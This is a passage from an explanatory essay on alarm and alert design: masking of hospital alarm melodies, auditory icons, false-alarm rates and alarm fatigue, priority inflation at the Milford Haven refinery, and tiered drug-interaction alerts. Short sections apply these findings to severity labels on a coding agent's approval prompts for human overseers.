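In a 2008 article, Block conceded the faults of the melodies and called for their replacement. The article's title was St Paul's question about who will prepare for battle if the trumpet gives an uncertain sound. The standard did not offer an alternative set of sounds until 2020.

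### Alarms that hide one another

Even a nurse who knew all eight melodies might not hear them. A tone makes the ear less sensitive to other tones of similar pitch, and several tones together have a stronger effect. Psychologists call this masking when it makes a sound inaudible. Hospital alarms had this problem before the melodies were introduced. In 1993, Canadian researchers analysed 49 hospital alarms and found 25 pairs in which one alarm could completely mask the other.

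Whether other alarms mask a melody depends on exactly when they start, and no listening experiment could try every combination of start times. In *A Formal Approach to Detecting and Correcting Simultaneous Masking*, Bolton's team, which included Edworthy and Andrew Boyd, searched them all by computer. They combined the equations for masking with model checking, a computer science method. A model checker goes through every state that a system could reach and either proves that a fault cannot occur or returns an example of how it occurs. The researchers let the alarms start at any time and looked for the fewest other alarms that could mask each melody completely.

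When all the alarms were equally loud, it took four to six others to hide a high-priority melody. That is fairly reassuring, since few people could follow so many alarms anyway. But the standard lets alarms on one device differ by up to 10 decibels, and two or three others could hide a melody that was 10 decibels quieter than they were. When the melody was 23 decibels quieter, one other alarm could hide any melody except the general one. Alarms on different devices can easily differ by more than 10 decibels, because the standard sets no common volume.

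The priority levels worked better than the melodies. Lower-priority alarms could mask part of a high-priority alarm but never all of it, even when the team played the high-priority alarm at 35 decibels and the others at 80. At some volumes, though, the medium-priority heart alarm was easier to mask than the low-priority sound.

To check the equations, Bolton's team had 28 nursing students listen to overlapping tones and judge whether a particular alarm was among them. The students missed about a third of the alarms that should have been audible and almost half of those that should have been masked. In both cases, when the alarm was absent, they reported hearing it about 30 per cent of the time. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.0 without masking and 0.5 with it. Masking therefore made the alarms harder to hear but not always inaudible, and the students did poorly even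 without it.

Hospitals can reduce masking by setting alarms of the same priority to the same volume, since turning up one important alarm helps it mask the others. Manufacturers can also vary the timing, because the uniform rhythm that makes the melodies hard to tell apart also lets them line up and mask each other. When Bolton's team gave each melody its own note and pause lengths, within the limits of the standard, high-priority melodies could no longer completely mask one another at any volume. Partial masking was as common as before.

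### Auditory icons

The Plymouth group set out to replace the melodies with auditory icons, which are everyday sounds so obviously connected to what they stand for that people would hardly need to learn them. The group used focus groups, questionnaires and their own discussions to choose drumming like a heartbeat for the heart and circulation, a rattling pillbox for drug delivery, and similar everyday sounds for most of the other conditions. For the general alarm, they sped up the existing sound, which clinicians already knew.

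They made four candidate sets. The first used the auditory icons alone, and the second added a short abstract sound to each icon to mark it as an alarm. The third imitated the rhythm of an English phrase for each alarm, so the power-failure alarm had the beat of "power down". The fourth used simple effects, such as a falling tone, that even a cheap loudspeaker could reproduce.

Edworthy and colleagues gave each of 194 people either one of these sets or the melodies. Participants heard each sound once with its name, then tried to identify the sounds over ten rounds. Those with the icons were right about 80 per cent of the time in the first round and soon reached 90 to 95 per cent. Accuracy was lower for the simple effects, lower again for the word rhythms, and lowest for the melodies. Adding the abstract sound to the icons made no difference.

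In this experiment, every set also had one medium-priority and one low-priority sound besides the eight high-priority alarms. People identified the medium-priority sound 95 per cent of the time and the low-priority one 82 per cent, whichever set they had. Three levels that differ in rhythm and number of pulses are evidently much easier to learn than eight tunes. But each level below high had only one sound, whereas under the standard a nurse might have to tell eight medium-priority melodies from eight high-priority ones.

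A nurse on a ward with several beds also has to find the patient whose alarm is sounding. In a second experiment, 124 people each sat in the middle of a ring of eight loudspeakers and indicated on a tablet which one had played. They chose the wrong loudspeaker for one icon in ten and one melody in four. Icons are easier to locate because everyday sounds contain many frequencies at once. When the same researchers later tested the icons on people who were reading or doing arithmetic in a noisy room, errors rose to one in four, the same rate as for melodies heard in silence with no other task.

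Most participants in these experiments were young, and none had clinical training. The next test was at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami, mainly with doctors training in anaesthesia. After a short slide presentation of either the icons or the melodies, participants monitored simulated patients for 20 minutes and said what each alarm meant. Edworthy and colleagues report that participants identified around 80 per cent of the icons but fewer than 40 per cent of the melodies, and answered about a third faster with the icons. Some had probably heard the melodies at work, which should have made the melodies easier to identify. The icon group also reported less fatigue and workload on a couple of measures.

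The researchers then tested three versions of every icon, and most of their original choices proved best. In recorded noise from an intensive care unit, listeners could detect even the least audible icon when it was 10 decibels quieter than the noise. Still, the team that designed the icons also ran most of these tests, and the doctors in the simulation knew their task was to identify alarms. None of the experiments measured whether patients fared better.

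The standard's committees followed the work from early on, and an American industry association for medical instruments paid for much of it. The committees chose the icons that had an added abstract sound, now called a pointer. The pointer signals that the drumming or rattling is an alarm, and its form varies with the priority. A nurse can therefore hear what is wrong from the icon and how fast to act from the pointer. The melodies had combined both kinds of information in one string of notes.

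The IEC recommended auditory icons in the standard's second amendment in 2020, seventeen years after hospitals first had a standard containing melodies. The revision plan also included publishing the test results, so that manufacturers who preferred their own sounds could see what performance they had to match.

### Philips's softer alarms

Manufacturers do not have to follow the recommendation to switch to icons. Philips, a large maker of patient monitors, kept abstract tones when it redesigned its alarm sounds. In interviews, workshops and surveys, anaesthesia staff from seven countries told the company they wanted alarms that were less harsh and easier to tell apart by priority. Philips softened the low-priority alarm and lengthened the gaps between its tones, gave the medium-priority alarm a distinctive pitch and timing, and made the high-priority alarm less shrill.

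*Anesthesia Providers' Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System* (Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues, 2026) studied the change to the new alarm sounds at University Hospital Zurich. Ninety anaesthesia staff answered open questions about the old sounds in early 2024, and 77 of them answered the same questions about the new sounds after using them for four months. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and counted the comments.

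| Theme of the comments | Old sounds | New sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings about the alarms | 37 of 139 (27%) | 46 of 89 (52%) |
| Alarms do their job badly | 16 of 139 (12%) | 20 of 89 (22%) |
| Sounds should be easier to tell apart | 11 of 112 (10%) | 27 of 84 (32%) |

Staff liked the new sounds much better, but the share of comments complaining that the sounds were too alike tripled. Staff mostly had trouble telling medium from high priority with the old alarms, and low from medium with the new ones, which is probably less dangerous. Some also wrote that they failed to notice the new alarms in hectic moments.

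These are counts of comments, so they do not show how often staff mistook one alarm for another. There was no comparison hospital, and some complaints may have come from people who had spent years with the old sounds. Staff may also have mentioned priority more often because harshness no longer bothered them. Still, the redesign was meant to make priorities easier to distinguish, and staff did not notice an improvement.

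Gasciauskaite and colleagues point out that users tend to ask for better versions of what they already know. In about a tenth of the comments on what they expected from an alarm, staff asked for it to identify the problem. But nobody proposed a new kind of sound that could do so or mentioned the icons that the standard had recommended since 2020. Several staff suggested showing low-priority alarms only on the screen. On Philips monitors these alarms mostly concern technical matters that need no action from staff, so the idea is sensible if the hospital first checks that nothing important would go unseen.

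### Testing the signals for an agent's prompts

In 2003, the IEC published a sensible way of ranking harm, along with alarm melodies that nobody had shown people could learn. A company that builds a coding agent could easily make the same mistake. Its safety team might spend months deciding which commands count as high risk, and a designer might then choose the label in an afternoon. Overseers might not understand the label, even though the ranking behind it was sound.

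The Plymouth test is short enough for a company to copy, since each session took an hour at most. Besides collecting severity ratings, the company could show overseers each finished prompt once, explain its level, and then test whether they can name the level when the prompts reappear in random order. If overseers still confuse medium with high after ten rounds in a quiet room, the labels will not work when they are busy. The telephone line of the 1980s and the comments from Zurich both suggest that asking people which design they prefer is no substitute for this test.

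Approval prompts that share the same box, heading and buttons are a particular concern, because overseers can tell them apart only by the text of the command. The eight alarm melodies had a similar problem, since they shared one rhythm and listeners could tell them apart only by pitch. Prompts for severe actions could differ from others in layout as well as colour, just as high-priority alarms differ from medium-priority ones in both pulses and light.

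Like the icon and its pointer, the prompt could have two parts, one showing what the action affects, such as customer records or a folder of downloaded packages, and the other showing how severe the harm could be. An overseer who misreads the severity label on (d) would still see that the agent is about to delete customer data.

Masking matters less on a screen, where prompts can appear one at a time. It could become a problem again if one person supervises several agents that use similar chimes. Using different rhythms would then help, as would keeping routine requests silent.

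## False alarms from hospital patient monitors

A distinctive alarm sound is little use if the patient is usually fine when it goes off. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on the screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The hospital had already silenced the types of alarm it considered unimportant.

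Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. The monitors signalled three of these types as "crisis" alarms, with three beeps repeated continually, and the other three as "warning" alarms, with two beeps.

| Alarm | Level | Alarms reviewed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | Crisis | 158 | 32% |
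| Asystole (no heartbeat) | Crisis | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | Crisis | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | Warning | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (50 to 100 beats a minute from the lower chambers) | Warning | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | Warning | 1,260 | 97% |

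Overall, 82 per cent of the crisis alarms and 93 per cent of the warnings were false. One patient set off 45 per cent of the alarms reviewed, so the figures for a typical patient may be different. On most of the recordings, that patient's heartbeats looked too small for the monitor to count.

Many true alarms did not call for treatment either. Guidelines advise treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds and causes symptoms. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, 168 tachycardia alarms were true, and 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 were life-threatening, but nurses heard the same three beeps for them as for more than 3,000 false tachycardia alarms.

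Alarm fatigue occurs when staff hear so many false or irrelevant alarms that they stop noticing or responding to them. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) names it as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related incidents. The commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 such incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. In 36 of the incidents, someone had wrongly turned alarm signals off. Hospitals report voluntarily, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common such deaths are.

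In one case from 2010, a man in intensive care with a head injury had a rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen. Both set off alarms, but staff responded only an hour later, when a critical alarm, the most severe kind, signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then, the lack of oxygen had caused irreversible brain damage. Responding to the earlier alarms might have saved him.

It is hard to tell how much has changed since then, because two later papers take their ranges from earlier research. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, from 2021, reports 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, with 86 to 99.5 per cent of monitor alarms false. *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, from 2023, reports that 72 to 99 per cent are false.

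### Why a sensitive detector is usually wrong

Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 short stretches of heart recording, and 100 of them contain a dangerous rhythm. It detects 99 per cent of the dangerous stretches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are true.

In general, let b be the base rate (the share of cases that are dangerous), h the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that set one off). A share b × h of all cases is dangerous and sets off an alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and sets one off anyway. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore

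PPV = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

When danger is rare, b is tiny, so false alarms outnumber true ones unless the false-alarm rate f is tiny too. A perfect hit rate would raise the monitor's PPV only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent.

Manufacturers can cut false alarms by requiring stronger evidence or a longer disturbance before the alarm sounds, but then the monitor misses some dangers or reports them later. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting ten seconds before sounding the tachycardia alarm would have removed 85 per cent of the true alarms, all for brief episodes. They rejected a 30-second wait as too long because every episode that lasted 30 seconds was a cardiac arrest.

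Using more of the available evidence avoids this trade-off. The San Francisco monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity through seven leads, each giving a different view of the heart. In 91 per cent of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead clearly showed a heartbeat. Movement such as brushing teeth could look like a lethal rhythm on six leads while the seventh showed a normal one. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, so a nurse checking the alarm there might also have seen what looked like a lethal rhythm.

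When danger is rare, a monitor's silence is far more reliable than its alarm. The monitor in the example stays silent for 98,902 stretches, and only one of them is dangerous.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, a behaviour called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

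Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent are true, responding to every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time, but responding to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If missing a danger is much worse than making an unnecessary check, people should respond to every alarm even when only 25 per cent are true, so severity should often decide whether they respond.

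Each alarm showed the students how severe it was, with a green, yellow or red light and a cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a doctoral thesis apparently based on the same experiment, reports that an alarm's severity changed response rates only modestly. Ignoring a red alarm in the experiment would hurt nobody, so the colours might matter more in a real cockpit. Still, the result suggests that a more alarming label may not make up for an unreliable alarm.

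Average response rates can hide large differences between people. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students do arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of chemicals for faults. The share of alarms that were true was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. By the second half of the session, the 10 per cent group responded to 16 per cent of alarms on average, while the 70 and 90 per cent groups responded to almost all. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 students ignored more than 90 per cent of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

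Ignoring the alarms was sensible for students in the 10 and 30 per cent groups, because a missed fault lost them two points, the same as a needless repair, and they had no way to check an alarm. A nurse, by contrast, can look at the patient, and missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than walking to the bedside for nothing. In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let people check alarms against other data. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore an alarm after many false ones. The reduction held even when checking took more effort, but the workload from other tasks did make a difference.

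Similarly, an overseer who can quickly see whether the reset in (b) would erase unsaved edits has less reason to guess from past prompts.

### Damage to compliance and reliance

Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (not checking when there is no warning). This distinction implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance.

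*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that said "one" when it detected such a failure. One aid was perfect, another caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the third caught only eight failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

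Students with the perfect aid responded to true alarms in 0.41 seconds. Those whose aid missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds, so misses had not hurt compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms usually responded to true ones, but apparently only after checking the gauge. They took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds the unaided group needed in comparable trials.

The prediction failed for reliance. As expected, students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more and controlled the ball worse. But students with the false-alarm aid also controlled the ball poorly while the aid was silent, even though its silence always meant the gauge was safe.

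Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so lose trust in the whole system. Participants may also have checked the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. That seems plausible because the aid sounded an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. They did two rounds without help and two in which a red or green cue appeared before each grid, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right. They complied with red cues equally well whether green cues were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. They relied on green cues when red cues were right 95 per cent of the time, but gave them no measurable weight when red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time,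 even though the green cues were then right 90 per cent of the time.

A difference in visibility can't easily explain this. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them stop trusting its all-clear. It is less clear that misses leave compliance intact, because they reduced it slightly in Rice's 2009 experiment with aerial photographs. But all three experiments contradict the idea that false alarms affect only compliance.

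Red labels on harmless actions like (a) could therefore also make overseers distrust prompts with no label. This distrust could help in a case like (c), where the dangerous request looks ordinary, if it led overseers to check the request. But the students' extra checking made them perform worse on their other task, and an overseer with hundreds of prompts to answer may not check at all.

### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

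An alarm can also show how likely it is to be true. Researchers tested these likelihood alarms in 1988, using coloured lights in one version and synthetic speech in the other. The alarms helped people divide their attention between two tasks, but only when the workload was high, and only four people took part. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people with likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall but are better at picking out the true ones.

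A Berlin experiment published in 2014 compared the two kinds of alarm directly. Sixty people worked with a simulated chemical plant like the one Manzey and colleagues used. Half had a system with a green light for "ok" and a red light for a fault. The other half had a system with the same threshold for leaving green, but it showed amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. In 100 containers, this second system gave 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, and 14 of the red alarms were true.

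When people could not check the containers, those with the two-colour system responded to about two-thirds of its red alarms. Those with the three-colour system responded to 99 per cent of red alarms and 31 per cent of amber warnings. The three-colour group made fewer wrong decisions and did more arithmetic. When people could check, both groups were equally accurate, but the three-colour group still did more arithmetic because it acted on most red alarms without checking.

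Grading the alarms thus restored the response to red alarms but moved the cry-wolf effect to the amber ones. That may be acceptable when the alarms are about faulty chemicals, but in a hospital some of the ignored amber warnings would be about patients in danger.

A later experiment in the same laboratory found a simpler remedy, which was to require stronger evidence before giving an alarm. The experiment included two systems with only green and red lights, one sensitive and one stricter. In the sensitive system 43 per cent of alarms were true, and in the stricter one 69 per cent. The stricter system missed more faults by itself, but people responded to nearly all of its alarms, so people and system together missed fewer faults than with any other design. A three-level system did not do statistically significantly better than the sensitive one. A four-level system did, but 10 of its 14 users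 treated the lowest warning as green.

Faults were common in this experiment (30 per cent of containers) and the penalty for missing one was again no greater than for a needless repair, so the result doesn't justify a less sensitive alarm for cardiac arrest. Manufacturers would also hesitate to sell an alarm that misses more dangers by design, since they could be held responsible for each miss.

Graded alerts don't always help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that they didn't improve attention in a simulated air-traffic task. But those alerts were based on the distance between aircraft, which is closer to urgency than to likelihood.

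### When most "high" alarms are false

The San Francisco crisis level was well designed in that it covered rhythms that can kill within minutes, and its three repeated beeps were distinct from the two beeps of a warning. But only 18 per cent of crisis alarms and 7 per cent of warnings were true, so a nurse who heard either would usually find nothing wrong. An 18 per cent chance of a lethal rhythm easily justifies going to the bed every time, but the experiments suggest that many people would respond less often, at a rate closer to the share of alarms that are true.

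Hospitals can make this worse by raising an alarm's level to get attention. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment in hospital, and the manufacturer had set its alarm to a silent message. The San Francisco hospital raised it to a warning, which led to 4,361 audible alarms in a month. After the count, the hospital made them silent again. Drew and colleagues describe another project that had set the same alarm to the crisis level to make sure nurses looked at it. Nurses there would have heard the same sound for this rhythm as for a stopped heart.

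A coding agent that labels every recursive deletion "high" has the same problem. If 20 of 1,000 deletions would destroy something nobody can restore, the label is right 2 per cent of the time. If the assessor first checks whether the files can be downloaded or rebuilt, and this clears 95 per cent of the harmless deletions and none of the harmful ones, the label appears 69 times and is right 29 per cent of the time, an improvement that a better colour or a clearer word could not produce.

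Overseers can stop taking even an accurate label seriously. A "high" label is wrong on (a), because the folder is easy to replace, but correct on (d), even if the deletion goes as planned. The overseer sees a red label and no harm in both cases, and may conclude that red means little. Stating severity and likelihood separately might help. In the Berlin experiment, people trusted the three-colour system more than the two-colour one, possibly because an intact container doesn't prove a "possible fault" warning wrong. A prompt such as "unlikely to fail, but customer data would be lost for good" would also remain credible after a hundred uneventful deletions, though the Berlin researchers tested only grades of likelihood, not this combination.

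## Priority levels at a refinery and in prescribing software

If most of the alarms in a control room are labelled "high", operators learn almost nothing from the label, even if every alarm is true. This happened at the Texaco oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, before an explosion on 24 July 1994.

### The Milford Haven explosion

An electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units that morning. Operators kept pumping liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, because the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. The flare's pipework could not take so much liquid. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously,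 and caused about £48 million of damage.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. The refinery had set 87 per cent of the control system's 2,040 alarms to high priority, although many only gave information. The most important alarm warned of liquid building up in the drum that protects the flare, but a high-priority label could hardly have made it stand out among so many others.

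Better priorities might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also criticised screens that gave no overview of the plant, and training that had not prepared operators for a long disturbance. But the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes the same problem at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

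### What a crowded top level costs

Suppose 100 alarms go off and five are critical, meaning that someone must act at once. All five are labelled "high", along with some of the others. The more alarms share that label, the less an operator learns from seeing it.

Information theory can express the loss as a single number. If an alarm has probability q of being critical, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

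H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Without labels, q is 0.05 and the uncertainty is 0.286 bits per alarm. If n of the 100 alarms are labeled "high", the average remaining uncertainty is n/100 × H(5/n), because the other alarms are certainly not critical.

| "High" labels among 100 alarms | Chance that a "high" alarm is critical | Uncertainty removed by the label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
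| 35 | 14% | 28% |
| 87 | 6% | 4% |
| 100 | 5% | 0% |

Time pressure makes the problem worse. At the Milford Haven rate, 100 alarms arrive in just under four minutes. An operator who spends ten seconds on each "high" alarm would need 50 seconds for five of them, almost six minutes for 35, and more than 14 minutes for 87.

The middle rows are realistic. The Energy Institute gives 35 per cent as the actual share of high-priority alarms in oil and gas, petrochemicals and power generation. The figure is the same for all three, so it is probably a rough estimate. The 87 per cent comes from Milford Haven, but it describes how the system was set up, and the alarms that went off that day may have had a different mix.

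This crowding of the top level is called priority inflation. It happens because an engineer who rates an alarm too low may be blamed for an accident, but nobody notices when an alarm rated too high makes every other "high" alarm slightly less useful.

### Reviewing every alarm

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). Two later standards, the American ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, recommend much the same procedure, which engineers call rationalisation.

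The plant's managers first write down what counts as an alarm and how to set its priority. A team of operators and engineers then reviews the alarms against those rules and records the reasons for each decision. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives two tests for every alarm. Operators must have a defined response and enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A signal with no defined response isn't an alarm, though it may belong in a log.

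The team ranks the remaining alarms by severity and response time. EEMUA's *Alarm Priority* defines priority this way, and the medical standard's grid uses the same two scales. For example, a rising level in the flare drum could lead to an explosion within the hour, and operators can prevent it by cutting the flow, so its alarm gets high priority. If a spare pump stops while the main one is running, operators may only need to book a repair, so a low priority or a log entry is enough.

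Unlike the medical standard, the industrial guides also recommend how often each level should appear, with about 80 per cent of alarms at low priority, 15 per cent at medium and 5 per cent at high. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives these shares and a target of about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes, which is roughly how long an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The guide calls more than ten alarms in ten minutes a flood. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

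The shares apply to the alarms that operators receive. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* explains that the shares in the settings can be quite different, because some alarms go off far more often than others. Some engineers prefer to score every alarm in the settings and give high priority to the top 5 per cent. This guarantees a short list, but it ranks alarms only against each other, so a plant with many explosion hazards would have to give some of them medium priority.

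The 5 per cent figure is better used as a check. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, if the share is much higher, either the plant is grossly unsafe or the priorities are wrong. The centre then recommends reviewing the full list, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make things worse. It also suggests replaying the alarms of the past month or year to see how the proposed settings would have performed.

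A review can still leave operators with too many alarms. At one petrochemical plant in the Energy Institute's briefing, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. After the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent, the average rate fell by 26 per cent, from about ten alarms every ten minutes to seven or eight.

Even a good alarm is a weak last defence because it depends on the operator responding correctly. HSE guidance typically assumes that, in a well-designed system, the operator will fail to do so one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. If a failure would be catastrophic, the plant therefore also needs protection that works without the operator.

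### Severity tiers for drug alerts

Alerts in prescribing software more closely resemble an agent's approval prompt. When a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes, the software interrupts with an alert. The harm hasn't happened yet, and the doctor can usually dismiss the alert and carry on. Some hospitals sort these alerts into priority levels, which they call tiers.

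*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one of them displayed the alerts differently according to their severity. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from the year beginning in February 2004 and counted how often prescribers heeded them.

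| Severity of the interaction | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100 per cent compliance with the most severe alerts doesn't measure persuasion, because at the hospital with tiers those alerts were hard stops. The software refused to accept both drugs together. The moderate alerts are a better test of persuasion, and prescribers heeded almost three times as many of them where there were tiers.

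But nobody assigned the hospitals to their systems at random, so differences in staff, patients or software may have affected the result. The hospital with tiers also interrupted its prescribers less often. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide by Paterno's co-author Tejal Gandhi, gives this as the likely reason for the higher figure. The benefit may therefore have come from removing minor alerts rather than from labelling the others.

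At the hospital without tiers, prescribers heeded 34 per cent of the most severe alerts and 10 per cent of the moderate ones, although the software displayed them all the same way. They evidently recognised many of the dangerous combinations from the drug names.

### A hospital that lost its tiers

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made roughly the opposite change in May 2015, when it replaced its own outpatient record system with a commercial one from Epic. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the switch with the six months after.

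The old system blocked the most severe combinations with a red box. For medium ones, it showed a yellow box and required the prescriber to give a reason for going ahead. Minor interactions appeared only as a line of text at the top of the screen. In the new system, as the hospital had set it up, all three tiers interrupted the prescriber without blocking anything, and they differed only in colour, icon and label.

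Prescribers had heeded 100 per cent of the most severe alerts, because they had no choice, and 29.3 per cent of the medium ones. After the switch to the new system, they heeded 8.4 per cent of the most severe alerts and 7.5 per cent of the medium ones. The new system used a different list of interactions, so the tiers did not contain the same drug pairs, but the rates also fell for identical pairs.

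| Drug pair | Tier in both systems | Heeded before | Heeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | Most severe | 100% (blocked) | 22% |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | Most severe | 100% (blocked) | 18% |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | Medium | 32% | 18% |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | Medium | 30% | 9% |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | Medium | 21% | 6% |

Colour, icon and label together barely changed what prescribers did, with a gap of less than one percentage point between the two tiers. This is the most worrying result for anyone designing a severity signal.

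Alert fatigue seems to have been a small part of the problem, even though interrupting alerts had risen from about two per 100 orders to eleven. In March 2016 the hospital began hiding minor alerts unless a prescriber asked to see them, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Prescribers then heeded 12.7 per cent of the most severe interaction alerts, up from 9.1, and 9.2 per cent of the medium ones, up from 6.9. Fatigue could have played a larger part if prescribers had lost trust in the alerts and needed longer than six months to regain it.

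Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong tiers mattered most. They may be right, but the switch also changed three other things. Alerts now appeared when prescribers signed the order, after most of their work was done, instead of when they chose the drug. Several alerts could appear together, and prescribers could dismiss them all with one click. Prescribers also no longer had to give a reason. To support their view, Wright and colleagues cite Paterno's figures as the effect of adding tiers to a single system. The figures came from two different hospitals, so they are weaker evidence than that description suggests.

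### A block that delayed treatment

If labels do so little, a hospital might block more drug combinations instead. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-absolute block at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals. The block covered one pair of drugs that can cause severe bleeding when taken together: the anti-clotting drug warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

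The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, one group could not order the combination without phoning the pharmacy, while the other saw an ordinary warning they could easily dismiss. Strom's team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57 per cent) and 20 of 148 in the other (14 per cent). At the second group's rate, the blocked group would have given about 26 desired responses, so the block added about 85.

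The university's review board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the blocked group had received a drug late when they needed it immediately. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four was harmed.

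The trial could not show whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody knows how many of the 85 extra responses prevented a bleed. Under the approval rule, B > p × H, a hard stop is right only if the benefit B of going ahead never exceeds the expected loss, p × H. That is close to true for a few drug pairs, but it was not true for warfarin and this antibiotic. Brigham and Women's old system had placed the same pair in its medium tier, where prescribers could proceed if they gave a reason.

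Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, point out that companies compiling lists of drug interactions have to judge a generic case rather than an individual patient. One expert on their panel argued that a drug pair deserves a higher severity rating when an easy alternative exists, since there is less reason to accept the risk. This makes the label less clear, because it combines an action's severity with its benefit, but it is a sensible rule for deciding what to block.

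Other alerts have also had harmful side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all the studies reported better prescribing. But in one, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart operations.

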